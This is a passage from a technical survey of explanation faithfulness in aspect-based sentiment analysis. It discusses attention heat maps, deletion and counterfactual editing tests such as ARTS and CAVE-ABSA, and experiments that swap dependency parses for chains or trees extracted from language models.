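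Banerjee and colleagues call these two percentages comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but they count changes of label, whereas DeYoung and colleagues measure changes in confidence. As a result, higher sufficiency is better in Banerjee's version but worse in DeYoung's. Banerjee's abstract describes both measures as evidence of weaker grounding, although sufficiency improved by the paper's own definition. The paper justifies this by arguing that the combination suggests the model picks evidence that would make a tidy summary. That may be right, but someone who saw only the sufficiency figures would conclude that English explanations are more faithful.

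*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several different measures and reporting where they disagree. If a paper has room for only one, the choice should depend on what readers will take a highlight to mean. In most ABSA papers, a heavily highlighted "dreadful" beside the label "negative" suggests that the model needed the word, so comprehensiveness is the natural choice. The paper should measure it for highlights of one or two words, since the sentences are short, and report any negative values separately rather than only in an average. It should also specify how it removed the words and give the score for random highlights of the same length. Sufficiency is the better test of a claim that the highlighted words are enough, but a sentence with two opinions needs a second run that removes only the words about the other aspect. ROAR is suitable for finding out which words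 in a dataset carry the sentiment, so its results describe the reviews more than any one model.

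## Deletion and editing experiments on sentiment models

Two studies apply deletion tests to models that predict sentiment toward a particular target. Zhong and colleagues checked whether attention weights identify the word that a model depends on most. *Investigating the Saliency of Sentiment Expressions in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Wagner and Foster, 2023) tested words selected by LIME, gradients and human annotators. Other researchers rewrite the opinion in a sentence and check whether the prediction changes with it. These editing tests don't evaluate highlights directly, but they can show that a model doesn't work the way its highlights suggest.

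### Sentiment between a source and a target

Zhong and colleagues studied a task closely related to ABSA. The model receives a sentence with two marked phrases, a source and a target, and predicts the sentiment from the source toward the target. In their example "I respect my collaborator", the sentiment from "I" toward "my collaborator" is positive, but readers can't tell from the sentence what the collaborator thinks in return. As in ABSA, the right answer depends on which part of the sentence the question is about.

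The experiments used two corpora. MPQA (Multi-Perspective Question Answering) records positive, negative and neutral attitudes. GFBF (GoodFor/BadFor) records whether one person or event helps or harms another, as in "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", where socialized medicine is bad for Medicare. Both corpora include human rationales, which average fewer than two words in GFBF ("hurt" in this example) and more than four in MPQA.

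The model is a bidirectional LSTM with attention. The attention score for each position depends on the hidden state there, the LSTM's final state, and the position's distance from the source and from the target. Placeholders replace the source and target words in the model's input.

To evaluate the attention weights, the researchers did the following for each sentence:

1. They computed the leave-one-out score of each word. The word with the highest score counts as the most influential.
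2. They sorted the words by attention weight, highest first.
3. They counted how many words a reader would have to check, in this order, to reach the most influential one. This number is "probes-needed".
4. They added up the attention weights of the words ranked above it. This sum is "mass-needed".

Suppose that for "service" in the running example, a model gives "was" a weight of 0.45, "service" 0.25 and "dreadful" 0.15, and that "dreadful" is the most influential word. Probes-needed is then 3 and mass-needed is 0.70. (The formula in the paper adds 1 to the mass, but all the reported values are below 1, so the researchers must have left this out.)

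These measures avoid the noise that unimportant words add to Jain and Wallace's correlations. Masking is also less of a problem here than in many deletion tests, because training included sentences in which the same mask replaced a random 6% of the words, so an input with one masked word is not unusual for the model.

The results for GFBF are below. "Untrained" attention is ordinary attention, which learns only from the sentiment labels. In the other two rows, the model also learned from human rationales.

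| Attention | Probes, correct predictions | Probes, wrong predictions | Mass, correct predictions | Mass, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.46 | 8.71 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Trained on 100 rationales | 2.06 | 3.24 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Trained on all rationales | 2.02 | 2.68 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

With untrained attention, the two or three darkest words in the heat map often did not include the word that mattered most to the prediction. Untrained attention was no better at finding the human rationale, which took 8.00 probes on average, so these heat maps were neither faithful nor plausible.

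Zhong and colleagues go further and describe untrained attention as systematically wrong, because its mass-needed is above the 0.5 they expect from random attention. But 0.5 is the right baseline only if the weights are nearly equal. In a 20-word sentence where one word has a weight of 0.9 and the others share the remaining 0.1, the average mass-needed is 0.90 if the most influential word is equally likely to be any of the 20. A value of 0.78 could therefore come from attention that is concentrated on a few words and unrelated to the influential one, rather than systematically wrong. The number of probes is ambiguous too, because a random order takes $(n+1)/2$ probes on average in a sentence of $n$ words, so 8.5 probes would be chance level for 16 words and better than chance for longer sentences.

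The Medicare example suggests why attention misses the word behind the prediction. The untrained model attends to the target, "Medicare", although its input has a placeholder there instead of the word. The hidden state at that position can be useful only for what the LSTM has carried over from other positions, and the word just before it is "hurt". The model may well have based its answer on "hurt", but a heat map would shade "Medicare".

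### Training the attention on human rationales

To train the attention, Zhong and colleagues added a second term to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,\alpha), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,\alpha) = -\log m - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t \in R}\log \alpha_t$$

Here $R$ is the set of $m$ positions in the human rationale, and $A$ is a target distribution that spreads attention equally over them. The KL divergence is zero when the model's weights $\alpha$ match $A$, and it grows as the rationale words lose weight. For the one-word rationale "hurt", it is $-\log \alpha_t$, which is 3.0 when the word has a weight of 0.05 and 0.1 when the weight is 0.9. For pairs of unrelated phrases, the target is equal weight on every word. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.3 after one attempt and kept it there, so that careful tuning could not explain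 the results.

The training also raised accuracy on pairs that do have a relation, from 80.4% to 88.7% on GFBF and from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA. The more standard method of training the model to predict the same rationales as a side task reached only 85.1% and 63.0%.

The number of probes fell from about 8.5 to 2, and only 100 rationales were needed for most of that drop. But the two figures describe different models. The second model is more accurate and probably relies more on words like "hurt", so the training may have changed what the model uses as well as where its attention falls. The result is a good reason to train attention this way on similar data, but it does not make the heat maps of ordinary models more trustworthy. Even after training, attention was a worse guide when the prediction was wrong, which is when someone debugging a model most needs an explanation.

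### Plausible but unfaithful attention on MPQA

The MPQA results are the clearest case in this literature of attention that is plausible but not faithful. The researchers showed crowd workers the attention of the trained and untrained models on sentences that both had classified correctly. In about 700 judgements, the workers found the trained attention sensible 93.3% of the time and the untrained attention 87.9% of the time. They judged the trained attention better in 34.7% of cases and the untrained attention better in 18.0%; the rest were ties. Yet reaching the most influential word with the trained attention took 16.98 probes and a mass of 0.688.

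People found nearly nine in ten heat maps sensible before the attention had any training on rationales, so their approval is a very weak test.

Zhong and colleagues suspect the long MPQA rationales are to blame. In "dissatisfaction over", the model probably doesn't need "over", but training pushes half of the attention onto it. The leave-one-out score may also be at fault, because longer expressions are more likely to contain redundant words like "slow" and "rude". If every word in a sentence has a low score, the top-ranked word is almost arbitrary, and no attention map could be expected to find it. Masking the whole rationale at once would have shown whether the model relied on it. The paper also gives no probes-needed figure for untrained attention on MPQA, so training may have improved faithfulness there without making it good.

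### Which words are enough for BERT

Wagner and Foster trained BERT for aspect-based sentiment analysis on the English restaurant and laptop reviews of SemEval 2016. They gave it each sentence together with a question such as "restaurant: What do you think of the QUALITY of FOOD?". They masked words only in the sentence, so the question always specified the aspect.

They scored every word with LIME and with a gradient method. LIME used 10,000 random maskings of each sentence. The gradient method multiplied each word's input vector by the gradient and took the length of the result. They then kept the highest-scoring quarter, half or three quarters of the words and masked the rest.

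As in ROAR, they masked the training and test data in the same way and trained twelve new classifiers for each kind of mask, each with a different random seed. The scores therefore measure what a classifier can learn from the words, not what the first classifier used.

Wagner and Foster did not test attention, so their study provides no evidence about attention maps, though it shows how well other kinds of highlight can do on ABSA data. As reasons for caution about attention, they cite Jain and Wallace's paper and later results in which gradients gave more faithful highlights than attention in seven of eight settings.

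They also had human rationales from *Sentiment Expression Boundaries in Sentiment Polarity Classification* (Kaljahi and Foster, 2018), which had annotated the same reviews with sentiment expressions, the words that convey the sentiment toward a given aspect. Two annotators who marked the same sentences agreed well, with F1 scores of 86% on laptops and 91% on restaurants.

These are the average test accuracies. With the full sentence, the classifier was right 84.6% of the time.

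| Words | Accuracy with only these words | Accuracy without these words |
|---|---|---|
| LIME's top quarter | 82.6% | 69.3% |
| Gradient method's top quarter | 79.3% | 75.1% |
| Random quarter | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| LIME's top half | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| Gradient method's top half | 83.5% | 71.1% |
| Random half | 77.2% | 76.3% |
| Sentiment expression for the aspect | 90.1% | 78.1% |
| Sentiment expressions for all aspects in the sentence | 87.5% | 72.8% |

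These figures should be compared with 69.3%, the accuracy of a classifier given none of the review's words. It still receives the aspect, the type of review (restaurant or laptop) and the number of masked words, so it does a few points better than always answering "positive" (65.8%). The full sentence raises accuracy by 15.3 points. The quarter of the words selected by LIME recovers 13.3 of those points, the quarter selected by the gradient recovers 10.0, and a random quarter recovers 2.9. Removing LIME's quarter returns accuracy to 69.3%, so a new classifier could learn nothing useful from the other three quarters.

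This is a strong result for LIME, but the second classifier gets some help from the first. In a sentence with two opinions, LIME can pick "dreadful" for the service because the original model has already connected the two. The new classifier then only has to recognise "dreadful" as negative. The human annotations help even more, since the annotators have found the right opinion for the aspect every time. This is probably the main reason accuracy is higher with only the sentiment expression than with the full sentence. Wagner and Foster reasonably conclude that the ordinary classifier doesn't use these words to their full potential. Finding the words that apply to the aspect seems to be harder than recognising their sentiment.

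### Where the selected words differ from the human rationales

LIME's words scored well, but they often differed from the words the annotators chose. Wagner and Foster measured the overlap with an F1 score, leaving out function words like "the". The best length for each method gave about 60%, close to the 60.6% from highlighting every word. Choosing the best length separately for each sentence raised the score to 81% for the gradient method and 84% for LIME. This requires knowing the human answer in advance, but it suggests that much of the disagreement was about how many words to highlight, not which ones rank highest.

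Some of the other differences may reflect how the model works. The gradient method often highlights words that name the aspect, such as "food" and "service". These express no sentiment, but a model might need them to find the right opinion. Both methods also favour "but". Wagner and Foster's word counts imply that, when each method selected half of the words in each sentence, LIME picked 80% of the occurrences of "but" and the gradient method picked 74%. A model could use "but" legitimately, as a sign that the opinion is about to change, or it could have learned to treat the word as mild evidence for "negative". These experiments can't show which.

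### Opinions about other aspects

Removing the sentiment expression for the aspect lowered accuracy to 78.1%, still 8.8 points above the classifier given no words. This is partly because reviewers who like one thing tend to like the others. In "Great food and the prices are very reasonable", a classifier without "great" can still use "very reasonable" to predict that the opinion of the food is positive. When Wagner and Foster also removed the expressions for the other aspects, accuracy fell to 72.8%.

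When the right expression was available, adding the other aspects' expressions lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 87.5%, presumably because the classifier sometimes relied on the wrong one. The drop comes from a small part of the data, since only about 15% of the sentences have more than one annotated aspect.

Wagner and Foster infer that the ordinary classifier doesn't rely only on the opinion about the right aspect. This is likely, but retraining can't establish it, because a classifier that never sees "great" has to learn to use "very reasonable". The editing experiments test it by changing the opinion about another aspect and running the same model again.

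### Do empty annotations give away the neutral label?

The 90.1% may also be too high because a classifier can learn to label a fully masked sentence "neutral". Kaljahi and Foster distinguished neutral sentences that express an opinion, such as "The food was OK", from those that express none, such as "We had lunch in that restaurant last week". The second kind has no sentiment expression to annotate, so keeping only the sentiment expression leaves every word masked.

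Kaljahi and Foster had noticed that their models seemed to learn this, and Wagner and Foster also found signs of it. When they masked all the sentiment expressions, accuracy was still about 3.5 points higher than with no words at all. They attribute 3.1 of those points to neutral cases, since a sentence without any masks in this version of the data suggests a neutral label.

Of the test cases, 3.4% have an empty annotation. Even if the ordinary classifier got all of these wrong and the classifier with only sentiment expressions got them all right, they would account for only 3.4 points of the 5.5-point difference between the two. At least 2.1 points must therefore come from sentences that contain a sentiment expression.

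Those sentences may contain a subtler clue to the label. Only about 5 or 6% of the test cases are neutral, and more than half of these seem to have empty annotations, so a visible expression makes "neutral" very unlikely. The annotators also knew the correct label when they chose the words, which could have influenced their choice in doubtful cases. Measuring accuracy on the positive and negative cases alone would remove the empty sentences from the comparison, but not any influence from the annotators' knowledge of the label. For now, 90.1% is best treated as an upper estimate of the accuracy possible from the opinion words alone.

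### Reversing the opinion instead of deleting it

For *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries*, Xing, Jin and colleagues (2020) built the Aspect Robustness Test Set (ARTS) by editing the 2014 SemEval test sentences. They had found that in 83.9% of the original laptop cases and 79.6% of the original restaurant cases, all the aspects in the sentence have the same sentiment, so a model can get these right by using an opinion about a different aspect. On the restaurant cases where the target aspect's sentiment differs from that of all the others, their best model was 63.9% accurate, compared with 86.7% overall.

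ARTS has three kinds of edit. The target aspect in this example is "burgers".

| Edit | Sentence | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tasty burgers, and crispy fries. | positive |
| Reverse the opinion of the target | Terrible burgers, but crispy fries. | negative |
| Reverse the opinions of other aspects | Tasty burgers, but soggy fries. | positive |
| Add opposite opinions of new aspects | Tasty burgers, crispy fries, but poorest service ever! | positive |

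A program made the edits, using annotations that link opinion words to the aspects they describe. It replaced opinion words with antonyms or, where it found no suitable antonym, added "not". It also adjusted conjunctions like "and" and "but". Two native speakers then judged over 92% of the sentences to be fluent and over 93% to have the intended sentiment, and annotators corrected the rest.

Unlike deletion, editing produces a sentence in normal English. It is also a more demanding test, because replacing "tasty" with "terrible" adds evidence for "negative", whereas deleting "tasty" only removes evidence for "positive". A model that relies on the opinion word should therefore change its label after the replacement.

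These are the results on restaurant reviews for six of the nine models tested. The last column counts a prediction as correct only if the model is also right on every edited version of the sentence.

| Model | Original test | Target reversed | Others reversed | Opinions added | All versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 76.0% | 29.0% | 61.3% | 52.3% | 14.6% |
| MemNet | 75.2% | 27.5% | 73.7% | 60.7% | 21.5% |
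| ASGCN | 77.9% | 35.6% | 79.5% | 65.0% | 24.7% |
| BERT without the aspect | 80.6% | 44.8% | 57.2% | 30.9% | 10.9% |
| BERT | 83.0% | 63.0% | 83.3% | 79.2% | 54.8% |
| BERT with extra training on reviews | 86.7% | 72.8% | 81.8% | 80.3% | 59.3% |

The fourth row shows a BERT model that is not given the aspect whose sentiment it must predict. It is still more accurate than ASGCN and MemNet on the original test, so good accuracy on that test does not show that a model connects aspects with opinions.

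The ASGCN paper's case study compares heat maps from ASGCN and MemNet. On the restaurant sentences in which the editing program could reverse the opinion of the target, ASGCN was right 86.8% of the time before the edit and 35.6% after it. It was therefore right about the original but wrong about the edited version in at least 51% of these cases. Suppose ASGCN shades "tasty" when it labels the burgers positive. A reader would expect the label to change when "tasty" becomes "terrible", but that expectation would be wrong about half the time or more.

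This doesn't quite prove that a highlight on "tasty" is unfaithful. ASGCN might depend on "tasty" but fail to understand its replacement, especially if that is a rare antonym or a "not" in front of the old word. The fourth row, BERT without the aspect, supports this explanation. That model can't match opinions with aspects, but it handles reversed targets better than ASGCN does, probably because it understands negation and unusual words better. It can do this without knowing the aspect because many sentences have only one, so reversing that opinion reverses the whole sentence's sentiment. ASGCN is much better than this model when the edit adds opinions about new aspects, so its attention, graph layers or position weights must help separate the aspects.

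Position alone may explain that. ARTS always adds the new opinions at the end of the sentence, usually far from the target, and ASGCN gives distant words less weight. Xing and colleagues found that the most robust models without BERT were the two with explicit position information. Models with attention but no position information did worse, so attention based on the aspect was not enough to stop other opinions from affecting the predictions.

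None of these results includes the attention weights for the edited sentences. A useful next step would be to compare how often reversing the target's opinion word changes the label when a heat map shades that word and when it doesn't. If the label changes no more often when the word is shaded, readers can't use the shading to tell when the model relies on the word.

### Training on the edits

Xing and colleagues also trained the models on the original training sentences together with edited versions. The share of restaurant sentences for which the model got every version right rose from 24.7% to 61.5% for ASGCN and from 54.8% to 74.8% for BERT. It also rose, from 10.9% to 45.8%, for a BERT model that isn't given the aspect and so can't have learned to connect opinions with aspects. More likely, that model learned patterns in the edits, for example that a string of complaints at the end of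 the sentence doesn't count. Some of the improvement in the other models could have the same cause.

Training on naturally written sentences gives a cleaner result. The researchers used MAMS (Multi-Aspect Multi-Sentiment), a set of restaurant reviews in which every sentence has at least two aspects with different sentiments. Training on MAMS instead of SemEval raised ASGCN's score on the edited SemEval sentences from 24.7% to 46.5% and BERT's from 54.8% to 62.8%. BERT without the aspect scored 13.0%, only slightly higher than before.

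### Later results on ARTS

Newer models do better on ARTS, though reversing the target is still the hardest edit. *DINER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests a model designed to remove two biases, one from the aspect alone and one from the context of the review. The table combines its results with those Du and colleagues reported for GHI, the hypergraph model with adaptive hyperedges. Gaps mean the paper gives no figure. "All right" is the share of original sentences for which the model got every version right.

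| Model | Restaurants, accuracy | Restaurants, all right | Laptops, accuracy | Laptops, all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 79.2% | 45.0% | 68.9% | 46.4% |
| GraphMerge | | 57.5% | | 52.9% |
| RoBERTa | 79.3% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 56.3% |
| DINER, based on RoBERTa | 82.5% | 64.0% | 76.5% | 59.4% |
| DeBERTa | 75.0% | | 67.7% | |
| GHI, based on DeBERTa | 81.1% | | 76.1% | |

The accuracy columns overstate the models' robustness because ARTS includes the original sentences, which make up about a third of the set. RoBERTa's 79.3% on restaurants combines 85.2% on the originals, 83.5% with opinions added, 82.7% with other opinions reversed and only 64.1% with the opinion on the target reversed. DINER raised accuracy on the target-reversed sentences to 70.7%.

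If GHI's figures also cover the whole set, and it did as well on the originals as in its main results (91.0% on restaurants and 86.1% on laptops), we can estimate that it was right on about 77% of the edited restaurant sentences and 71% of the edited laptop sentences. That is a clear drop, but GHI still did better overall than plain DeBERTa, by 6 points on restaurants and 8 on laptops. The DeBERTa figures come from another research group, so differences in training may explain some of the gap.

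GraphMerge, which combines several dependency trees, scores only slightly higher than plain BERT did in the original ARTS experiments. It scores slightly lower than the BERT model with extra training on reviews, which uses no tree. On these figures, dependency trees seem to help less than extra training on reviews.

ChatGPT and RoBERTa are equally accurate on restaurant reviews, but ChatGPT gets every version of a sentence right far less often, so its errors must be spread over more sentences. However, the ChatGPT results come from GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so they are weak evidence about current language models.

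### Edits that change one opinion at a time

*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen, 2026) presents CAVE-ABSA, a method that rewrites only the opinion of the target aspect. For example, it changes "lasts all day" to "drains quickly", whereas a program that swaps single words might produce something like "poor and smooth". The sentiment model should then change its prediction for the target and keep its predictions for all the other aspects, so the same edited sentence tests both.

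| Model | Accuracy on original sentences | Prediction for the target changes | Predictions for other aspects stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.6% | 61.3% | 78.4% |
| RoBERTa | 85.4% | 66.8% | 81.7% |
| T5 | 84.1% | 70.5% | 79.2% |
| DeBERTa | 87.2% | 72.1% | 83.5% |

The last column bears on the question that Wagner and Foster's retraining left open, because here the model stays the same and only the opinion about one aspect changes. If a model used only the opinion words for the aspect it was classifying, its predictions for the other aspects would almost never change. They changed in 16.5% of the measured cases with DeBERTa and 21.6% with BERT. Even the best of these models therefore seems to let an opinion about one aspect affect its prediction for another, and highlighting only the opinion word for the aspect being classified would not show this.

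The true rates are probably somewhat lower, because some of the edits are flawed. CAVE-ABSA generates many candidate edits and keeps those that pass automatic checks. Of the edits it kept, 92.4% reversed the sentiment toward the target and 91.1% preserved the sentiment toward the other aspects. Some changed predictions may therefore be correct responses to a flawed edit, and some unchanged ones may be correct as well.

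The checks could also bias the sample. One check keeps an edit only if an ABSA classifier predicts the new sentiment for the target and the old sentiment for everything else. This removes edits that the classifier gets wrong, and similar models would probably have gotten many of them wrong too. The table may therefore make the models look better than they would on a random sample of well-written edits.

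## Experiments that replace the dependency tree

Papers on graph models often credit the dependency tree with linking each aspect to the right opinion word. If that is why the models work, they should do clearly worse with a tree that doesn't encode grammar. Researchers can test this by retraining the same network on such a tree and comparing the accuracies.

*On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) reports an early test of this kind, on tasks other than ABSA. The test used networks that combine the words of a sentence by following its parse, and replaced the parses with trivial trees, such as one that always branches to the right. The trivial trees did about as well as the parses, or better, on all ten tasks. Trees worked best when they put the crucial words close to the network's final output.

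### Chains instead of parses

Dai and colleagues ran the fullest version of this test for ABSA. They used ASGCN, R-GAT and PWCN (proximity-weighted convolution network), which uses only distances in the tree and gives more weight to words that are fewer links from the aspect. Their control was a chain that links each word only to the words directly before and after it. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over three training runs, with a plain bidirectional LSTM for comparison.

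| Model | Tree | Restaurants 2014 | Laptops 2014 | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | none | 77.59 | 70.06 | 71.39 |
| ASGCN | parser | 81.42 | 75.54 | 72.36 |
| ASGCN | chain | 80.89 | 73.98 | 71.96 |
| PWCN | parser | 80.89 | 75.86 | 72.10 |
| PWCN | chain | 80.78 | 73.35 | 71.24 |
| R-GAT | parser | 82.14 | 76.49 | 74.57 |
| R-GAT | chain | 80.53 | 74.14 | 73.41 |

On restaurant reviews, ASGCN beats the BiLSTM by 3.83 points with the parser tree and by 3.30 points with the chain, so the chain keeps 86% of the gain. It keeps 72% on laptop reviews and 59% on Twitter. The Twitter figure means little because the whole gain there is about seven of the 692 test tweets.

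R-GAT keeps about 64% of its gain on each dataset but loses between 1.2 and 2.4 points of accuracy, more than ASGCN loses on any of them. PWCN's accuracy hardly changes on restaurant reviews but falls by 2.5 points on laptop reviews. All three models lose the most accuracy on laptop reviews, so the parse seems to contribute something there.

The comparison with the BiLSTM overstates how much the chain helps, because ASGCN also adds attention, position weights and a mask. In the original ASGCN paper, the version without graph layers scored 73.51% on laptops. The full version scored almost the same as Dai and colleagues' run with the parser tree, so comparing across the two papers seems reasonable. On that comparison, the graph layers add about two points with a parser tree and half a point with a chain. The chain keeps most of ASGCN's advantage on laptops mainly because most of that advantage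 doesn't come from the tree.

### How much grammar is left in a chain

A chain also retains some grammatical structure. Dai and colleagues found that about half of the links in their parser trees join neighbouring words. A chain keeps all of these links and removes the long-distance ones. It has the same total number of links as the parse, so about half of its links are grammatical.

Replacing the dependency tree with a chain that links adjacent words does no harm in "great food but the service was dreadful!". Two graph layers over the chain reach two words in each direction, which is enough to connect "food" to "great" and "service" to "dreadful", but not to connect either aspect to the other's opinion word. The parser tree does worse here because it puts "dreadful" within two links of "food".

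The parse should help when the opinion word is far from its aspect and close to another one. *Graph Ensemble Learning over Multiple Dependency Trees for Aspect-level Sentiment Classification* (Hou, Qi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The exterior, unlike the food, is unwelcoming." Counting commas, "unwelcoming" is seven places from "exterior" and three from "food", but a correct parse links it directly to "exterior". If such sentences are rare in the test data, a chain can match the parser tree on average and still fail on them.

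A random tree removes far more grammar. If every tree is equally likely, a random one for a 20-word sentence shares only about a tenth of its links with the parse. *Investigating Typed Syntactic Dependencies for Targeted Sentiment Classification* (2020) includes this control in a network where each word attends only to the words linked to it and also receives the grammatical label of each link. In the version without a tree, every word can attend to every other.

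| Tree | Restaurants 2014 | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.78% | 72.78% |
| Random tree | 78.97% | 71.20% |
| Parser tree, labels shuffled | 82.03% | 73.63% |
| Parser tree, no labels | 82.41% | 73.75% |
| Parser tree | 83.55% | 75.36% |

Averaged over ten random seeds, this network performs worse with random trees than with no tree, so it does depend on which words its tree links. But a random tree ignores the distance between words as well as grammar, since it is as likely to link an aspect to a word at the far end of the sentence as to the word beside it. Training the same network on a chain, which links each word to the next, would have shown how much of the drop in performance comes from losing grammar.

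Shuffling the labels removes more than half of the parser tree's gain, leaving 1.25 of 2.77 points on restaurant reviews and 0.85 of 2.58 points on Twitter. This makes the R-GAT result harder to interpret, because R-GAT also uses grammatical labels and a chain has none. Dai and colleagues mention the same problem for the trees they extracted from language models, where they used uniform artificial labels at a slight loss of accuracy. R-GAT may have lost more than ASGCN because of the missing labels, the missing links, or both.

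### Trees extracted from language models

Those trees came from a method called perturbed masking, which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, designed to find out what BERT knows about syntax without training a diagnostic classifier. It works like this:

1. Replace word $i$ with the mask token and record BERT's vector at that position.
2. Mask word $j$ as well and record the vector at position $i$ again.
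3. Take the distance between the two vectors as the impact of word $j$ on word $i$:

$$f(i,j) = \left\lVert H(x \setminus \{i\})_i - H(x \setminus \{i,j\})_i \right\rVert$$

4. Repeat this for every pair of words, then use a standard parsing algorithm to find the tree whose links have the highest total impact.

Suppose "service" is masked. If masking "dreadful" as well changes BERT's vector for "service" a lot, the tree will probably link the two words. The size of this change resembles a leave-one-out score, but it measures the effect on another word's vector, not on a sentiment prediction.

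The resulting trees are poor parses. On a standard set of 1,000 English sentences, they attached 41.7% of words to the right head, compared with 35.0% for a chain. Wu and colleagues then put BERT's trees into PWCN, which scored 75.99% on laptop reviews, compared with 76.08% with the parser tree and 74.39% with a chain. On restaurant reviews, it scored 81.21% with BERT's trees, 80.98% with the parser tree and 80.82% with a chain.

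Wu and colleagues concluded that the structure BERT learns is about as useful as the one linguists designed, or more so. But the restaurant results are within 0.4 points of each other, which is too close to support a ranking. A version of PWCN that ignores trees and counts the words between each word and the aspect scored 81.12% on restaurants, higher than the version with the parser tree. On laptops it scored 75.23%, 0.84 points more than the version with the chain. Distances along a chain are distances in the sentence, so these two versions get nearly the same information. A difference of almost a point can apparently come from small details or chance.

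Dai and colleagues repeated the experiment with all three networks, extracting trees from BERT and from RoBERTa, a similar model with better pretraining. They write that their PWCN results agree with Wu and colleagues', which is true for restaurants but not for laptops. On laptops, BERT's tree gave 73.82%, two points below the parser tree and close to the chain.

They also fine-tuned RoBERTa on the ABSA training data before extracting its trees. The table shows the effect on the 2014 restaurant reviews. The distance column gives the average number of links between aspects and sentiment words.

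| Tree | Links between neighbours | Distance | ASGCN | PWCN | R-GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 100% | 7.49 | 80.89% | 80.78% | 80.53% |
| RoBERTa | 70% | 5.05 | 81.16% | 81.16% | 81.42% |
| Parser | 51% | 4.46 | 81.42% | 80.89% | 82.14% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 51% | 3.56 | 82.31% | 82.40% | 82.76% |

Fine-tuning brought aspects closer to sentiment words than they are in the parse. One of the paper's two distance measures is rough, because its list of 46 sentiment words includes "just", "will" and "game". But the four trees rank in the same order on the other measure, which uses only the opinion words annotated for each aspect. Across three English datasets, the three networks were on average 1.1 points more accurate with the fine-tuned trees than with the parser's.

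RoBERTa's tree probably helps ASGCN because it carries some of what RoBERTa learned about which words matter for which aspect, not because its grammar is better. RoBERTa had learned from the sentiment labels of the training sentences, and with a simple classifier it is 87.37% accurate on these reviews, five points better than ASGCN with RoBERTa's tree. A link between "service" and "dreadful" in such a tree is decent evidence that the two words interact inside RoBERTa, but the prediction to be explained is ASGCN's, and ASGCN may not have used the link.

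### Strong encoders without a tree

Most networks in these experiments start from fixed word vectors and have to learn from a few thousand sentences how words affect each other. A pretrained encoder has already learned much of this. Dai and colleagues put the three tree networks on top of RoBERTa and compared them with RoBERTa plus a simple classifier.

| Model on top of RoBERTa | Restaurants 2014 | Laptops 2014 | Twitter |
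|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier, no tree | 87.37% | 83.78% | 77.17% |
| ASGCN, parser tree | 86.90% | 81.66% | 75.28% |
| PWCN, parser tree | 87.41% | 84.16% | 76.63% |
| R-GAT, parser tree | 87.43% | 83.43% | 74.42% |

The best tree network beat the simple classifier by less than one test case on restaurants and by two or three on laptops, but every tree network did worse than the classifier on Twitter. Replacing the parser trees with the fine-tuned ones changed little. Results were similar with the multilingual model XLM-R on restaurant reviews in other languages. No tree network beat the simple classifier in Dutch, while the best one was ahead by 0.7 points in French and 1.0 in Spanish.

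Poor tuning may have held back the tree networks. Their new layers need a higher learning rate than RoBERTa does, and Dai and colleagues suspect that poor settings explain the weak results of earlier RoBERTa-based models. Du and colleagues compared models in 2026, with five runs each. DAGCN, a graph network that filters dependency links by distance, added 0.5 points to BERT on restaurants and 2.0 on laptops, but only 0.2 and 0.8 to DeBERTa, a stronger encoder. Their own model, GHI, added slightly more to DeBERTa than to BERT, but much of its structure doesn't come from the parse.

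A pretrained encoder can connect most aspects with their opinions without being given dependency edges. When a paper adds a graph network on top of the encoder and presents a dependency path as the explanation, the encoder may have already connected the aspect with its opinion before the graph layers ran.

### Better parsers and several parsers

If grammar drives accuracy, a better parser should improve it. Wang and colleagues found that R-GAT's accuracy rose by 2.0 points on restaurants, 2.0 on laptops and 2.7 on Twitter when they replaced the Stanford parser with the Biaffine parser, which attaches 95.7% of words correctly on a standard test, compared with 94.1% for Stanford.

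This is a surprisingly large effect for such a small improvement in parsing, and other experiments give it little support. In *Investigating Typed Syntactic Dependencies for Targeted Sentiment Classification*, switching between the same two parsers improved the network's accuracy by about 0.2 points on both datasets. A still better parser raised accuracy by 0.1 points on restaurants and lowered it by 0.1 on Twitter. When Dai and colleagues trained R-GAT with the Biaffine parser, they got 82.14% on restaurants instead of the published 83.30%. That 1.16-point gap between two attempts at the same experiment is more than half the size of the reported parser effect.

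*BiSyn-GAT+* (2022) also reports better results with a better parser, though its models did well with the Stanford parser too. *How Important is Syntactic Parsing Accuracy?* (2017) tested an older kind of system that applies hand-written rules to the parse. It found that getting about 80% of the labelled links right was enough, and that more accurate parsing brought no clear benefit.

Parsers make different mistakes, which suggests combining their outputs. In the sentence about the unwelcoming exterior, one parser wrongly linked "unwelcoming" to "food", while another linked it to "exterior". Hou and colleagues built GraphMerge, which merges every link that any of three parsers proposes into one graph and runs a graph attention network over it. They also tried keeping only the links on which all three parsers agree. The reported results are averages over five runs, with standard deviations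 for rows that describe a single model.

| Graph on top of BERT | Restaurants 2014 | Laptops 2014 | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.43% ± 0.52 | 77.34% ± 0.90 | 73.47% ± 0.89 |
| One parser (lowest to highest of three) | 83.86–84.53% | 77.99–78.12% | 73.96–74.07% |
| Links all parsers agree on | 84.59% ± 0.61 | 78.65% ± 0.94 | 74.68% ± 0.83 |
| All links from all parsers | 85.16% ± 0.53 | 80.00% ± 0.63 | 74.74% ± 0.93 |

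Using all the links from the three parsers worked at least as well on every dataset as using only the links they agreed on, and clearly better on laptops, even though the full set must include more errors. Hou and colleagues think that keeping only the agreed links cuts the sentence into disconnected pieces, which is plausible. But the full set also brings aspects closer to their opinion words, and accuracy was higher when the two were one or two links apart.

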